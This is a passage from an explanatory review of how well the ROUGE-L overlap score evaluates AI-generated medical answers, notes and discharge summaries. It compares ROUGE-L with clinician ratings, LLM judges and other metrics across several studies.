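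|---|---|
| Describing a current problem as "history of" | 0.003 |
| Changing the patient's sex | 0.004 |
| Deleting a detail such as a dose or a side of the body | 0.007 |
| Adding an invented normal examination finding | 0.016 |
| Rewriting the main complaint as a wordy narrative | 0.030 |
| Deleting 15% of the words at random | 0.081 |

The wordy rewrite lowered the ROUGE-L score more than any of the other ten planted defects, including the factual errors. An invented normal finding lowered it about half as much, even though it could lead the next doctor to skip an examination.

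ROUGE-L would fall by the same amount as ROUGE-1 for deletions and additions, because the remaining words stay in their original order. With r = 0.85, the formula gives F = 0.919, a drop of 0.081, which matches the last row exactly. The two scores differ when a sentence moves. Gupta and colleagues also moved sentences from the treatment plan into the patient's history, and ROUGE-1 did not change. ROUGE-L, computed on the whole note as one sequence, would fall slightly because the moved sentences would be out of order.

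### How often small errors occur

A defender of ROUGE-L could say that these edits are artificial, because models rarely copy a reference and change one word. When a model writes something wrong, the surrounding text often differs from the reference too. If most bad answers are bad in many ways, a crude measure of overlap will still give them low scores.

*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L with an LLM judge on all the answers. Answers the judge marked correct had a higher ROUGE-L than those it marked incorrect about 88% of the time for one model and 83% for the other, a better result than BERTScore's. ROUGE-L's agreement with human raters was very low, with a coefficient of 0.14, but the researchers measured it on 200 answers they had deliberately chosen because ROUGE-L and the LLM judge disagreed on them, so that figure is a poor guide to ordinary answers.

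These were short factual questions, though, with answers such as "1813" that can be written in few ways. A consultation note has hundreds of words and many acceptable wordings, so differences in wording can easily affect the score more than an error does.

Small errors are also common in clinical notes. Clinicians who reviewed the 40 unaltered ACI-bench notes for Gupta and colleagues confirmed that 102 of the 1,878 sentences (5.4%), spread over 32 notes, contained something the conversation did not support. They also found that 368 of 2,062 facts from the conversations (17.8%) were missing when they should have been in the note, and every note had at least one omission. One note records tenderness in the left wrist of a patient who had come in with pain in the right arm.

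These counts are uncertain. The reviewers first found only 44 unsupported sentences, and the number rose to 102 after a further check by someone who could see an LLM judge's flags. Two clinicians who marked the same ten notes agreed only moderately on which sentences were unsupported.

The notes in that review are the references of a benchmark, but Gupta and colleagues also examined 1,446 AI-generated notes from a commercial product. Their LLM judges estimated that even the notes clinicians had rated highest left out about 21% of the facts, and that about 6% of their sentences were unsupported.

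Neither set of figures shows how many of the errors depend on a single word, such as a missing "not" or the wrong side of the body, so the defence is right that nobody has shown such errors to be frequent. But longer errors can also have little effect on the score. If 5.4% of the words in a note are in unsupported sentences, and none of those words match the reference, F falls by only about 0.05. Rewording a few correct sentences can lower F as much.

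## How the score depends on the reference text

ROUGE-L measures how close an answer is to one particular text, so the same answer can score high or low depending on who wrote the reference. Suppose a model tells a patient with a sprained ankle to "rest the ankle and apply ice for twenty minutes". Against the reference "rest the ankle and put ice on it for twenty minutes", it scores 0.80. Against "use a cold pack, keep weight off the foot and raise it", it scores 0.19. Both references are reasonable advice, but most test sets would contain only one of them. A reference can also be much narrower than the question, as in one benchmark's answer to a question about the sedative alprazolam.

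### One reference among many good ones

*References Matter* (2025) measured how the choice of reference text affects the scores of summaries, using three collections in which several people had summarized each document. SummEval has 100 news articles with eleven summaries each, GUMSum has 48 documents of 12 kinds with five summaries each, and DUC2004 has 489 news articles, most with four summaries of at most 75 characters. When the researchers scored each human summary against the others for the same document, ROUGE-L averaged only 0.29 in SummEval, 0.27 in GUMSum and 0.25 in DUC2004.

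They then tested whether the choice of reference changes which system ranks first. They picked one human summary per document at random, ranked all the systems by average score, and repeated this 100 times. Kendall's coefficient between pairs of these rankings measures how stable they are.

On SummEval, with 20 systems, the average rank correlation for ROUGE-L was about 0.62, which means that two equally reasonable sets of references put about 81% of the pairs of systems in the same order and reverse the rest. On GUMSum, with four large language models, the average was about 0.35, so about a third of the pairs were reversed, and some sets of references produced exactly opposite rankings.

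On DUC2004 the rankings hardly changed (0.98 to 0.99). The researchers suspect that the strict length limit explains this. Another likely reason is that the four models' ROUGE-L scores differed more there, ranging from 0.33 to 0.42 with all references in use, while on the other two collections they were within about 0.01 of one another. A single reference seems to be enough to rank systems only when their scores differ a lot.

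Other automatic measures have the same problem to varying degrees. BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings, was the most stable on SummEval and GUMSum, at 0.86 on both. BERTScore was more stable than ROUGE-L on SummEval (0.79) but less stable on GUMSum (0.17).

Rankings are more stable with more references. When the program took the best match among the references, ROUGE needed five to ten of them on SummEval to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. When it averaged over the references, ROUGE-L became more stable than BERTScore once there were more than three.

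Adding references does not necessarily make the score agree better with human ratings. On SummEval, whose ratings cover older systems, agreement on individual summaries improved with more references but remained weak. On GUMSum, where the summaries came from recent language models, adding references had no effect or made agreement slightly worse.

When a text is scored against several references and only the highest score counts, adding a reference can raise the score but never lower it, whether or not the text is correct. A ROUGE-L of 0.40 against four references is therefore a weaker result than 0.40 against one.

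Medical test sets are often larger than these collections, and over several thousand reports, chance differences between individual writers largely average out, but habits shared by a whole hospital do not. If one radiology department writes "heart normal, lungs clear" and another writes "the heart is of normal size and the lungs are clear", a model that has learned the first style scores 1 against the first department's reports and 0.53 against the second's. *References Matter* picked references at random, so it did not test for the effect of shared habits.

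*Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) addresses differences in style between chest X-ray reports. A language model rewrites each radiologist's report in another style, such as a structured layout or a more quantitative one, while keeping all the clinical content. A further check tests whether the new version is clinically equivalent to the original. Scoring the same generated report against both versions then isolates the effect of style on the score.

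References taken from an archive may also be worse than references written for the purpose. SummEval includes the highlights that the news site published with each article. *References Matter* scored these highlights against the ten summaries that people had written specially, and nearly all the systems did better than the highlights on the word-overlap measures. Medical studies use archived impressions and discharge summaries, which have a similar origin because they were written for colleagues and patients, not as model answers.

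### Content the model never saw

A doctor who writes a discharge summary has talked to the patient, may have read letters from other hospitals, and has decided what should happen next, while a model usually has only some of the notes. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how much of the reference a model could not get from the notes. They took 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a version of the Boston intensive care records, and gave the notes that doctors, nurses, radiologists and others had written during each stay to a general model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a medical model, Med42-v2-70B. The physician's discharge summary was the reference.

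The FairSumEval evaluation method uses another language model, which first splits both summaries into atomic facts, meaning single claims such as "the patient takes 25 mg of metoprolol". The model then checks whether the notes support every detail of each fact, and finally whether the other summary also contains it.

The physicians' summaries contained 33,522 facts, and the notes supported 6,301 of them (18.8%). The notes supported 65.4% of the facts in the general model's summaries and 63.5% of those in the medical model's.

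A fact without support in the notes may still be correct. It may be a decision the doctor made on the day of discharge, something the patient said, or a conclusion the doctor drew from several findings. The models also did not get laboratory tables or medication orders, so a correct dose could count as unsupported. In 86 of the 200 admissions, the notes were too long for the models, so the researchers kept only the earliest ones. The missing notes do not explain the low share of supported facts, because the share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions where all the notes fitted.

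The checking model also makes mistakes. Five clinicians reviewed 20 of its decisions about support and agreed with 19. A different language model checked about 800 decisions and disagreed with 10% of the "supported" labels and 14% of the "unsupported" ones. If the second model were right every time, the true share of supported facts would be about 28% instead of 18.8%. This correction is rough because the sample included facts from the generated summaries.

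An earlier study in which people made the decisions found a much larger supported share. In *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022) examined 772 segments of 24 discharge summaries from five Japanese hospitals. About 39% of the segments came from outside the records of the current stay, ranging from 23% to 60% depending on the hospital. Of this outside material, 43% came from the patient's older records, 18% from referral letters, and 11% from no document, probably from the doctor's memory or reasoning.

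Part of the gap between 39% and 81% comes from different definitions. Ando and colleagues counted a statement as coming from the records if a medical professional could easily infer it from them, but Dua and colleagues did not.

Either figure limits the ROUGE-L score that a careful model can reach. Suppose a model reproduces every supported passage of the reference word for word and writes nothing else. If supported and unsupported facts are about the same length, its F-measure is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the share of facts that are supported. This gives 0.32 with Dua's figure and 0.76 with Ando's.

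Dua and colleagues also measured how closely the generated summaries agreed with the physicians' summaries, separately for supported and unsupported facts. These are the counts for the general model.

| | Supported by the notes | Not supported by the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the physicians' summaries | 6,301 | 27,221 |
| Of these, also in the generated summaries | 2,091 | 516 |
| Facts in the generated summaries | 6,814 | 3,603 |
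| Of these, also in the physicians' summaries | 3,240 | 946 |

The two counts of shared facts differ because the model splits each summary into facts separately, and one broad fact in one summary may correspond to several narrow ones in the other. The researchers therefore take the average of the two counts, M, and divide it by the number of distinct facts in both summaries together:

Overlap = M / (facts in reference + facts in generated text − M)

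For the supported facts, M is 2,665.5 and the overlap is 2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5) = 0.255. This measure is called Soft IoU-S (intersection over union for supported facts), and the same calculation on the unsupported facts gives Soft IoU-NS. The published figures, averaged over admissions, are 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for unsupported ones. The medical model's figures were 0.236 and 0.026.

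Even on the facts it could have found, the general model missed two thirds of what the physicians included. It is fair to criticize a summarizer for a low Soft IoU-S, but a low Soft IoU-NS mostly reflects information the model did not have.

Across the 200 admissions, ROUGE-L correlated more strongly with agreement on unsupported content (Spearman correlation 0.49 for the general model and 0.42 for the medical one) than with agreement on supported content (0.10 and 0.21). The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with two other models.

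ROUGE-L correlates with Soft IoU-NS partly because most of the reference is unsupported content, which therefore contains most of the words available to match. Length may also contribute. The physicians' summaries had about 168 facts each and the general model's about 52, so both scores would tend to rise when a physician wrote an unusually short summary. The correlations show that ROUGE-L is a poor guide to how well a model extracts the information in the notes, but they do not prove that it detects matching unsupported facts as such.

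This also rewards models for guessing. Suppose the reference is "continue metoprolol 25 mg twice daily and see your cardiologist in two weeks", and the notes mention the drug but no appointment. A model that writes only "continue metoprolol 25 mg twice daily" scores 0.63. A model that adds an invented appointment, "and see your cardiologist in six weeks", scores 0.92.

### Floors and ceilings

Because the score depends so much on the reference, a value such as 0.40 means little without a floor and a ceiling for comparison. The floor is the score of a text that does not do the task, such as a summary of a different patient's stay. The ceiling is the score of a second qualified person who independently writes the same document. A model can exceed this ceiling, since it is a benchmark for good work rather than a mathematical maximum.

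Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, measured ROUGE-L on a public set of everyday questions and answers from Reddit, with about 12 human answers per question. An answer to a randomly chosen, unrelated question scored 0.162, and the question itself, repeated five times, scored 0.200. Two published systems built on large pretrained language models scored 0.161 and 0.185, both lower than the repeated question.

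To estimate the highest ROUGE-L score to expect, Krishna and colleagues scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers and got 0.212. The closest match between any two human answers to the same question averaged 0.262. Their system scored 0.244, higher than the longest human answer. But when they showed people both answers, 68% of the judgments favoured the human answer and 14% favoured the system's.

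The ceiling may be too low, since Reddit users can read the earlier answers and may avoid repeating them. A model's position between floor and ceiling also depends on how each is defined. With the copied question as the floor and the closest human pair as the ceiling, the system is 71% of the way up. With the random answer as the floor and the longest human answer as the ceiling, it is at 164%. In both cases, a good human answer scores at most 0.10 higher than a useless one.

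*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) measured a ceiling in medicine by scoring one clinician's answer to a patient's question about a wound against two other clinicians' answers. The clinician's answers scored 0.435 in English and 0.225 in Chinese. GPT-4o's answers scored higher in both languages, at 0.450 and 0.496. A model also scored higher than a clinician in a study of emergency handoff notes.

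Clinicians judged 97.5% of their colleagues' answers acceptable, compared with 86% of GPT-4o's answers in English and 66% in Chinese. Yim and colleagues gave the model an advantage by scoring its answers against three references and the clinicians' answers against two. That might explain the small difference in scores in English, but it is unlikely to explain why the model scored more than twice as high in Chinese.

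The score a random text gets varies between kinds of clinical text, and even between sections of one document. Yalunin, Umerenkov and Kokh (2022), in *Abstractive summarization of hospitalisation histories with transformer networks*, trained two models to write three sections of Russian discharge notes and scored a random text for comparison. For the treatment and test sections, the random text was a set of sentences from the patient's own records, which scored 0.044 and 0.078 respectively. For the recommendations, it was the real advice given to another patient, which scored 0.117, probably because such advice is often similar from one patient to the next.

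Radiology reports have even more stock phrases. Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, used the same report for every patient, whatever the X-ray showed. That report outscored several trained models on BLEU-4 and METEOR, which also compare a text's words with a reference. A high overlap score for a radiology model is therefore uninformative unless the paper also gives the score of a fixed report.

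The table puts the ROUGE-L figures side by side. A dash means that the study has no such figure.

| Text | Floor | Trained models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to everyday questions | 0.16–0.20 | 0.16–0.24 | 0.21–0.26 |
| Answers about wounds, English | – | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Answers about wounds, Chinese | – | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Discharge notes, treatment | 0.04 | 0.54–0.65 | – |
| Discharge notes, tests | 0.08 | 0.23–0.44 | – |
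| Discharge notes, recommendations | 0.12 | 0.39–0.61 | – |

No fixed ROUGE-L threshold, such as 0.5, can separate good scores from bad ones. A score of 0.15 would be below the floor for everyday questions but more than three times the floor for the treatment section of a discharge note. A score of 0.40 would be far above a second person's score on everyday questions and a little below a second clinician's score on wounds in English. In the treatment section, it would be below the score of the weaker of the two models.

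The discharge notes also show that a text with a lower score can be better. Two doctors compared the stronger model's sections with those written by hospital staff. In the tests section, where the model had its lowest ROUGE-L (0.44), they preferred the model's version in 27% of cases and the human version in 23%, and found the rest about equal. In the treatment section, where the model scored 0.65, they preferred its version in 24% of cases and the human version in 31%.

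Researchers can easily compute a floor by shuffling the generated texts so that each is scored against another patient's reference. A ceiling takes more work because a second clinician has to write the same document from the same information, though a sample of the test set may be enough. If the second clinician has only the notes that the model had, the ceiling also accounts for reference content that was missing from those notes.

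## Evidence from medical question answering

The wound answers that Yim and colleagues used to measure a ceiling are part of a larger test of automatic scores. The team collected 16,041 expert ratings of answers to medical questions in English and Chinese, then calculated how well a dozen scores, including ROUGE-L, agreed with those ratings.

The questions come from four collections. DermaVQA contains patients' questions about skin conditions and WoundcareVQA contains questions about wounds, both with photographs. LiveQA contains health questions that the public sent to the US National Institutes of Health, and MedDialog contains exchanges between patients and doctors on a Chinese website. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat generated the answers for every collection except LiveQA, whose answers and ratings come from a 2017 competition.

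Two dermatologists rated the English skin answers, and two doctors from surgery and emergency medicine rated the English wound answers. All four scored answers 0, 0.5 or 1 for completeness, factual accuracy, relevance, writing style and overall quality. They could see the reference answers but were free to disagree with them. One rater, who had trained at a Chinese medical school but had not done a residency, judged whether each Chinese answer was factually consistent with the references. ROUGE-L should track this judgment more easily, since agreement with a reference is closer to what it measures.

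### Agreement on single answers

The table gives Spearman coefficients between each score and the ratings. The English rows use the overall mark and the Chinese rows use factual consistency. The last column gives the range for three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

| Answers | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, English | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.35–0.42 |
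| Public health questions (LiveQA), English | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Wounds, English | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.37–0.40 |
| Skin, Chinese | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Patient–doctor exchanges (MedDialog), Chinese | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.29–0.31 |
| Wounds, Chinese | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.30–0.39 |

ROUGE-L correlated weakly with the ratings in five rows and not at all in the sixth. BERTScore and the three large judges correlated with the ratings more strongly than ROUGE-L in all six rows, and ROUGE-2 did so in every row except the English skin answers.

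The paper reports Kendall, Pearson and Spearman coefficients and their average. For ROUGE-L on the English skin answers, these are 0.18, 0.21, 0.23 and 0.20 respectively. The average mixes three different quantities, so it is not comparable with a coefficient from another study.

The advantage of LLM judges did not hold on every dataset. BERTScore did better than all three large judges on LiveQA, MedDialog and the Chinese skin answers. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically to grade text, had coefficients between 0.07 and 0.28, and did worse than ROUGE-L on the English skin answers (0.15) and on MedDialog (0.13). GPT-4o and Gemini also graded some of their own answers, which may have affected the marks they gave.

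The large gap between ROUGE-L and ROUGE-2 in Chinese probably comes from tokenisation, because the team's Chinese setting treats each character as a word. Many Chinese words have two characters, so a shared pair of characters is often a shared word, while single characters appear in many unrelated words. ROUGE-L can therefore count characters from unrelated words as matches if they appear in the same order. If this is right, splitting the text into words first would raise ROUGE-L's correlation, but the team did not test that.

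Noise in the ratings also lowers these figures. The p-values published for the English wound answers fit a sample of 558, twice the 279 answers in the test set, so the calculation seems to have counted the two doctors' marks on each answer separately instead of averaging them. Averaging would probably have raised the coefficients for every score, including the judges' scores.

Yim and colleagues also checked how often each score agreed with the clinicians on which of two systems answered a question better, or on whether they tied. ROUGE-L agreed with the clinicians in 49% of pairs on the English skin answers, 44% on the wound answers and 25% on LiveQA. The large judges agreed with them in 58% to 65% of pairs.

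This comparison penalizes ROUGE-L more than the correlations do, because a clinician and an LLM judge choosing from the same three marks both give many ties, while two ROUGE-L scores counted as tied only if they were less than 0.05 apart. On the writing style of the Chinese answers, ROUGE-L matched the rater in only 2% to 4% of pairs, and the other overlap scores did no better. This would be expected if the rater gave almost every answer the same mark.

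### Accuracy, completeness and style

The overall mark combines several qualities, but the ratings for the English skin and wound answers can be separated by quality. The coefficients are again Spearman, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge.

| Answers and rated quality | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: factual accuracy | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Skin: completeness | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
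| Skin: relevance | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Skin: writing style | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Wounds: factual accuracy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Wounds: completeness | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Wounds: relevance | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Wounds: writing style | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

On the wound answers, ROUGE-L had almost no correlation with factual accuracy (0.03) and correlated most with completeness (0.17). This is consistent with how the score is calculated, since a missing passage lowers it more than a wrong fact does. On the skin answers, however, factual accuracy had the highest of the four correlations, though it was still weak (0.23).

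Completeness was also the judges' weakest area. On the skin answers, DeepSeek-V3 had a coefficient of 0.17 for completeness, slightly below ROUGE-L's 0.19.

For answers about wounds, ROUGE-L's Pearson coefficients were much higher than its Spearman coefficients for both relevance (0.33 against 0.14) and style (0.32 against 0.10). A likely cause is a small group of very bad answers that also had very low ROUGE-L scores, since a few extreme points can raise a Pearson coefficient much more than a Spearman coefficient. If so, ROUGE-L was somewhat useful for identifying the worst answers about wounds but not very useful for ranking the rest.

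### When the raters agree, and when they don't

A weak correlation with unreliable ratings is little evidence about the quality of a score, so studies in which the raters agreed closely are more useful. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) put 25 common patient questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases, to seven language models. Three physicians who specialise in these diseases rated all 175 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. Accuracy covered medical correctness, freedom from misinformation and consistency with current standards of care. The physicians' ICC, in its stricter form, was 0.852.

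GPT-4's answers had the highest average mark, 4.77, so the team used them as references and scored the other 150 answers against them. ROUGE-L's Spearman correlation with the physicians' average mark was 0.325, compared with 0.361 for BLEU, 0.240 for METEOR and 0.406 for BERTScore. The correlations for the six LLM judges, which were also given the reference, ranged from 0.506 to 0.758, and GPT-4 had the highest.

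The average of three raters' scores with an ICC of 0.852 has a reliability of about 0.95, so disagreement among the physicians explains very little of ROUGE-L's shortfall. Poor references do not explain it either, since the physicians considered them nearly perfect. But GPT-4 wrote all the references, so ROUGE-L measured how closely the other models matched its wording. References written by several doctors might have given a different result. GPT-4 also had an advantage as a judge because it compared answers with its own, although its correlation with the physicians was still well above ROUGE-L's when it did not see the reference.

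Clinicians agreed much less in the validation of MedHELM, a large suite of medical tests for language models. MedHELM grades free-text answers with a jury of three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B). To check the jury, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had 20 clinicians rate 25 answers to patients' questions from MEDIQA and 31 consultation notes from ACI-Bench. At least two clinicians rated each text for accuracy, completeness and clarity on a five-point scale, and the team averaged the three scores.

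The table shows the ICC of each automatic score with the clinicians' average score, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last row is the average ICC between pairs of clinicians.

| Score | All 56 texts | ACI-Bench notes (31) | MEDIQA answers (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM jury | 0.474 (0.100–0.690) | 0.305 (0–0.670) | 0.625 (0.150–0.830) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.361 (0–0.630) | 0.445 (0–0.730) | 0.343 (0–0.710) |
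| BERTScore | 0.441 (0.050–0.670) | 0.250 (0–0.640) | 0.668 (0.250–0.850) |
| Between clinicians | 0.426 (0.295–0.585) | 0.458 (0.201–0.945) | 0.520 (0.500–0.534) |

The intervals are far too wide to establish Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury reflects clinicians' judgment better than ROUGE-L does. The jury's combined figure was higher, at 0.474 against 0.361 for ROUGE-L, but each figure is well inside the other's interval. ROUGE-L came out ahead of the jury on the notes, and BERTScore did on the answers. Every interval for ROUGE-L starts at 0, so the data are also compatible with no agreement between ROUGE-L and clinicians.

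The automatic scores' agreement with clinicians is not directly comparable to the clinicians' agreement with each other. The scores were compared with the average rating of at least two clinicians, which is a steadier target than the single colleague each clinician was compared with. The interval for clinicians on the MEDIQA answers (0.500–0.534) is also implausibly narrow for 25 texts, perhaps because very few pairs of clinicians rated the same ones.

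These ICCs look higher than the correlations in the other studies, but most of the difference comes from the formula. The team first standardised each rater's marks, subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts ROUGE-L and a five-point scale on the same footing. It then used a form of the ICC that estimates the reliability of the two sets of marks averaged together. If r is the Pearson coefficient between two standardised sets of marks, this ICC is

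ICC = 2r / (1 + r)

ROUGE-L's ICC of 0.361 therefore corresponds to a Pearson coefficient of about 0.22. The same conversion gives 0.31 for the jury, 0.28 for BERTScore and 0.27 for the clinicians with one another. The conversion is approximate because the clinicians' average marks vary a little less than one clinician's marks. ROUGE-L's 0.22 is close to its Pearson coefficients on the English skin and wound answers of Yim and colleagues (0.21 and 0.22).

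The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), repeats the combined figures and uses the same 56 texts. The jury's advantage over ROUGE-L was clearest on texts of middling quality, rated 3 to 4, where it outperformed ROUGE-L 62.5% of the time. Even on those texts, the jury's correlation with the clinicians was 0.414, close to ROUGE-L's 0.386. Over all texts, the jury did substantially better than the automatic scores in 32% to 34% of cases, and the automatic scores did better in 27% to 29%. The paper describes these as complementary strengths, a more modest claim than the preprint's.

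### Comparing models by their average scores

Many papers use ROUGE-L to compare models rather than single answers. Physicians' ratings of the answers about lymphatic diseases allow a small test of this use. The table shows each model's averages over the 25 questions.

| Model | Physicians (1–5) | ROUGE-L | GPT-4 judge (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 3.53 | 0.23 | 3.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.43 | 0.22 | 3.28 |
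| Qwen2 7B | 3.40 | 0.21 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 7B | 2.95 | 0.14 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3.2B | 2.93 | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2.64 | 0.17 | 2.52 |

ROUGE-L's ranking of the six models was closer to the physicians' than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They write that the rankings from the overlap and similarity scores did not match the physicians', and that several of these scores rated DeepSeek-R1 fairly highly. ROUGE-L put DeepSeek-R1 fifth and ordered 11 of the 15 pairs of models as the physicians did, with one tie, for a Kendall coefficient of about 0.55. The GPT-4 judge matched the physicians on 14 pairs (0.87). ROUGE-L's main mistakes were to put Llama 3.2 level with Mistral and to put Gemma 2 last. Six models is a very small sample, and most of the ROUGE-L averages differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

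Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, found less agreement between ROUGE-L and correctness, but used an LLM instead of clinicians to judge correctness. Buskila gave five models 50 consumer health questions from MedQuAD, whose reference answers come from US government health websites, and 50 questions about medicines from MedicationQA. Each model answered each question ten times, in at most six sentences, which gave 5,000 answers. Four of the models are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, was included as an outside comparison. The judge, an open model with 20 billion parameters, compared each answer with the reference and gave it a single mark from 0 to 1 for factual correctness and clinical safety.

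| Model | MedQuAD: ROUGE-L | MedQuAD: judge | MedicationQA: ROUGE-L | MedicationQA: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.165 | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.760 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.155 | 0.452 | 0.127 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.151 | 0.460 | 0.110 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 | 0.580 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

Llama 3.1 had the highest ROUGE-L on both sets of questions, but the judge placed it well behind GPT-4.1-nano on MedQuAD and last on MedicationQA. ROUGE-L and the judge ranked five of the ten pairs of models in the same order on MedQuAD and four on MedicationQA, which is no better than chance.

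Llama's lead over GPT-4.1-nano on ROUGE-L is not good evidence of a real difference, since their confidence intervals on MedQuAD overlap almost completely (0.154–0.189 and 0.146–0.182). The judge's intervals for the same two models do not overlap (0.480–0.643 and 0.656–0.798). The results therefore show ROUGE-L failing to separate two models whose answers differed a lot in quality, according to the judge, more than they show it ranking the worse model higher. BERTScore separated them no better, with all five models scoring between 0.843 and 0.848 on MedQuAD. Buskila attributes GPT-4.1-nano's ROUGE-L score to its restructuring answers more, which takes them further from the reference's wording, and recommends reading ROUGE-L only as a measure of closeness to the reference.

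One question in the study asked about the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, an inherited condition in which benign bone tumours grow. The reference answer lists two genes, EXT1 and EXT2, and GPT-4.1-nano gave both. MedGemma, a model that Google tuned on medical text, gave a different gene, GNAS. The judge gave GPT-4.1-nano an average score of 0.92 and MedGemma 0.00, but their ROUGE-L scores were nearly the same, at 0.15 and 0.16. MedGemma's answer shared enough general phrasing with the reference to make up for the wrong gene, even though the gene was what the question asked for.

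Like ROUGE-L, the judge can penalise a sensible answer when it marks against a single narrow reference. One MedicationQA question is whether the sedative alprazolam can lower blood pressure. The reference answer is only that alprazolam works as well as captopril, a blood pressure drug, in emergency patients whose systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) was above 160. Gemma 3 4B answered yes and got an average score of 0.83 from the judge. GPT-4.1-nano answered that doctors do not typically use or recommend alprazolam for high blood pressure, and got 0.04. Both statements can be true, and a clinician might prefer the more cautious one as advice to a patient.

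Buskila tested the judge's consistency with itself over five repeated gradings. The intraclass correlation coefficient was 0.94 on 22 MedQuAD answers and 0.69 on 25 MedicationQA answers. These figures do not measure whether clinicians would agree with the judge, and Buskila leaves a comparison with expert ratings to future work. The disagreement between ROUGE-L and the judge is therefore weaker evidence than the physicians' ratings in the study of lymphatic diseases.

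The repeated answers also show that much of the variation in wording is unrelated to content. When asked ten times to define afibrinogenemia (a rare bleeding disorder), Gemma 3 4B gave ten differently worded answers with nearly the same meaning, and the judge's average score was 0.95. Across all models and both question sets, 76% to 99% of answers had unique wording. A ROUGE-L score from a single run therefore depends partly on which wording the model happened to produce.

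*MedCite* (2025), a study of medical answers with citations, reports a positive relation between ROUGE-L and accuracy and cites this as a reason to use ROUGE to assess and improve output. It compares four versions of one system. Three had ROUGE-L scores between 17.0 and 18.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and accuracies between 83% and 86%. The fourth, which received the relevant documents instead of having to search for them, had a ROUGE-L score of 22.0 and an accuracy of 94%.

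The Pearson coefficient over these four points is 0.98, but it depends mostly on the fourth version. Among the other three, a new prompt raised ROUGE-L from 17.04 to 17.34 while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The comparison has no clinician ratings, and all four versions are of the same system, so their style probably varied less than it does between different models. The results support a narrow use of ROUGE-L within one system, where a large rise may well reflect a real improvement but a change of a few tenths of a point may not.

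### Safety

Yim, Zhao, Bedi and their colleagues did not ask for a separate safety rating, and Buskila's judge combined safety and correctness in a single score. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) cites an earlier study by Diekmann and colleagues, which found that automated quality metrics correlated poorly with medical experts' judgments of safety. This evidence is second-hand and concerns automated metrics in general, not ROUGE-L alone.

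The same is probably true of ROUGE-L, since one dangerous sentence, or one missing warning to go to hospital, barely changes the score. The result may depend on the kind of text, though. On dental and facial scan reports, *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) found moderate correlations, 0.45 to 0.48 in absolute value, between clinicians' safety ratings and the overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE-L.

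## Evidence from clinical notes and summaries

Clinicians can check a generated note or summary against its source, such as a consultation or a hospital record, and count omissions and fabrications separately. In studies that did this and also computed ROUGE-L, the score usually tracked omissions better than fabrications. The correlations range from near zero to about 0.8, and much of that variation seems to come from how the researchers counted errors and how the reference texts were produced.

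### Omissions and fabrications

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, compared 21 metrics with expert annotations of seven sets of generated texts, 9,858 in all. For three of the sets, annotators with a medical background split each text and its reference into single facts and counted those that were correct, wrong, fabricated or omitted. The team then computed

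Fabrication rate = fabricated facts / facts in the generated text

Omission rate = omitted facts / facts in the reference

The other four sets are sections of consultation notes from an in-house Microsoft collection. For these, annotators highlighted wrong phrases and marked where something was missing, and the team divided the counts by the number of words.

The table gives Pearson coefficients for the F-measure of ROUGE-L. Factual accuracy is also an F-measure, which combines the share of generated facts that are correct with the share of reference facts that the text reproduces. ROUGE-L should fall as errors rise, so the ideal value in the last two columns is −1.

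| Texts | Number | Factual accuracy | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sections of visit notes (MTS-Dialog) | 400 | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.41 |
| Conclusions of radiology reports (MEDIQA-RRS) | 182 | 0.44 | −0.29 | −0.69 |
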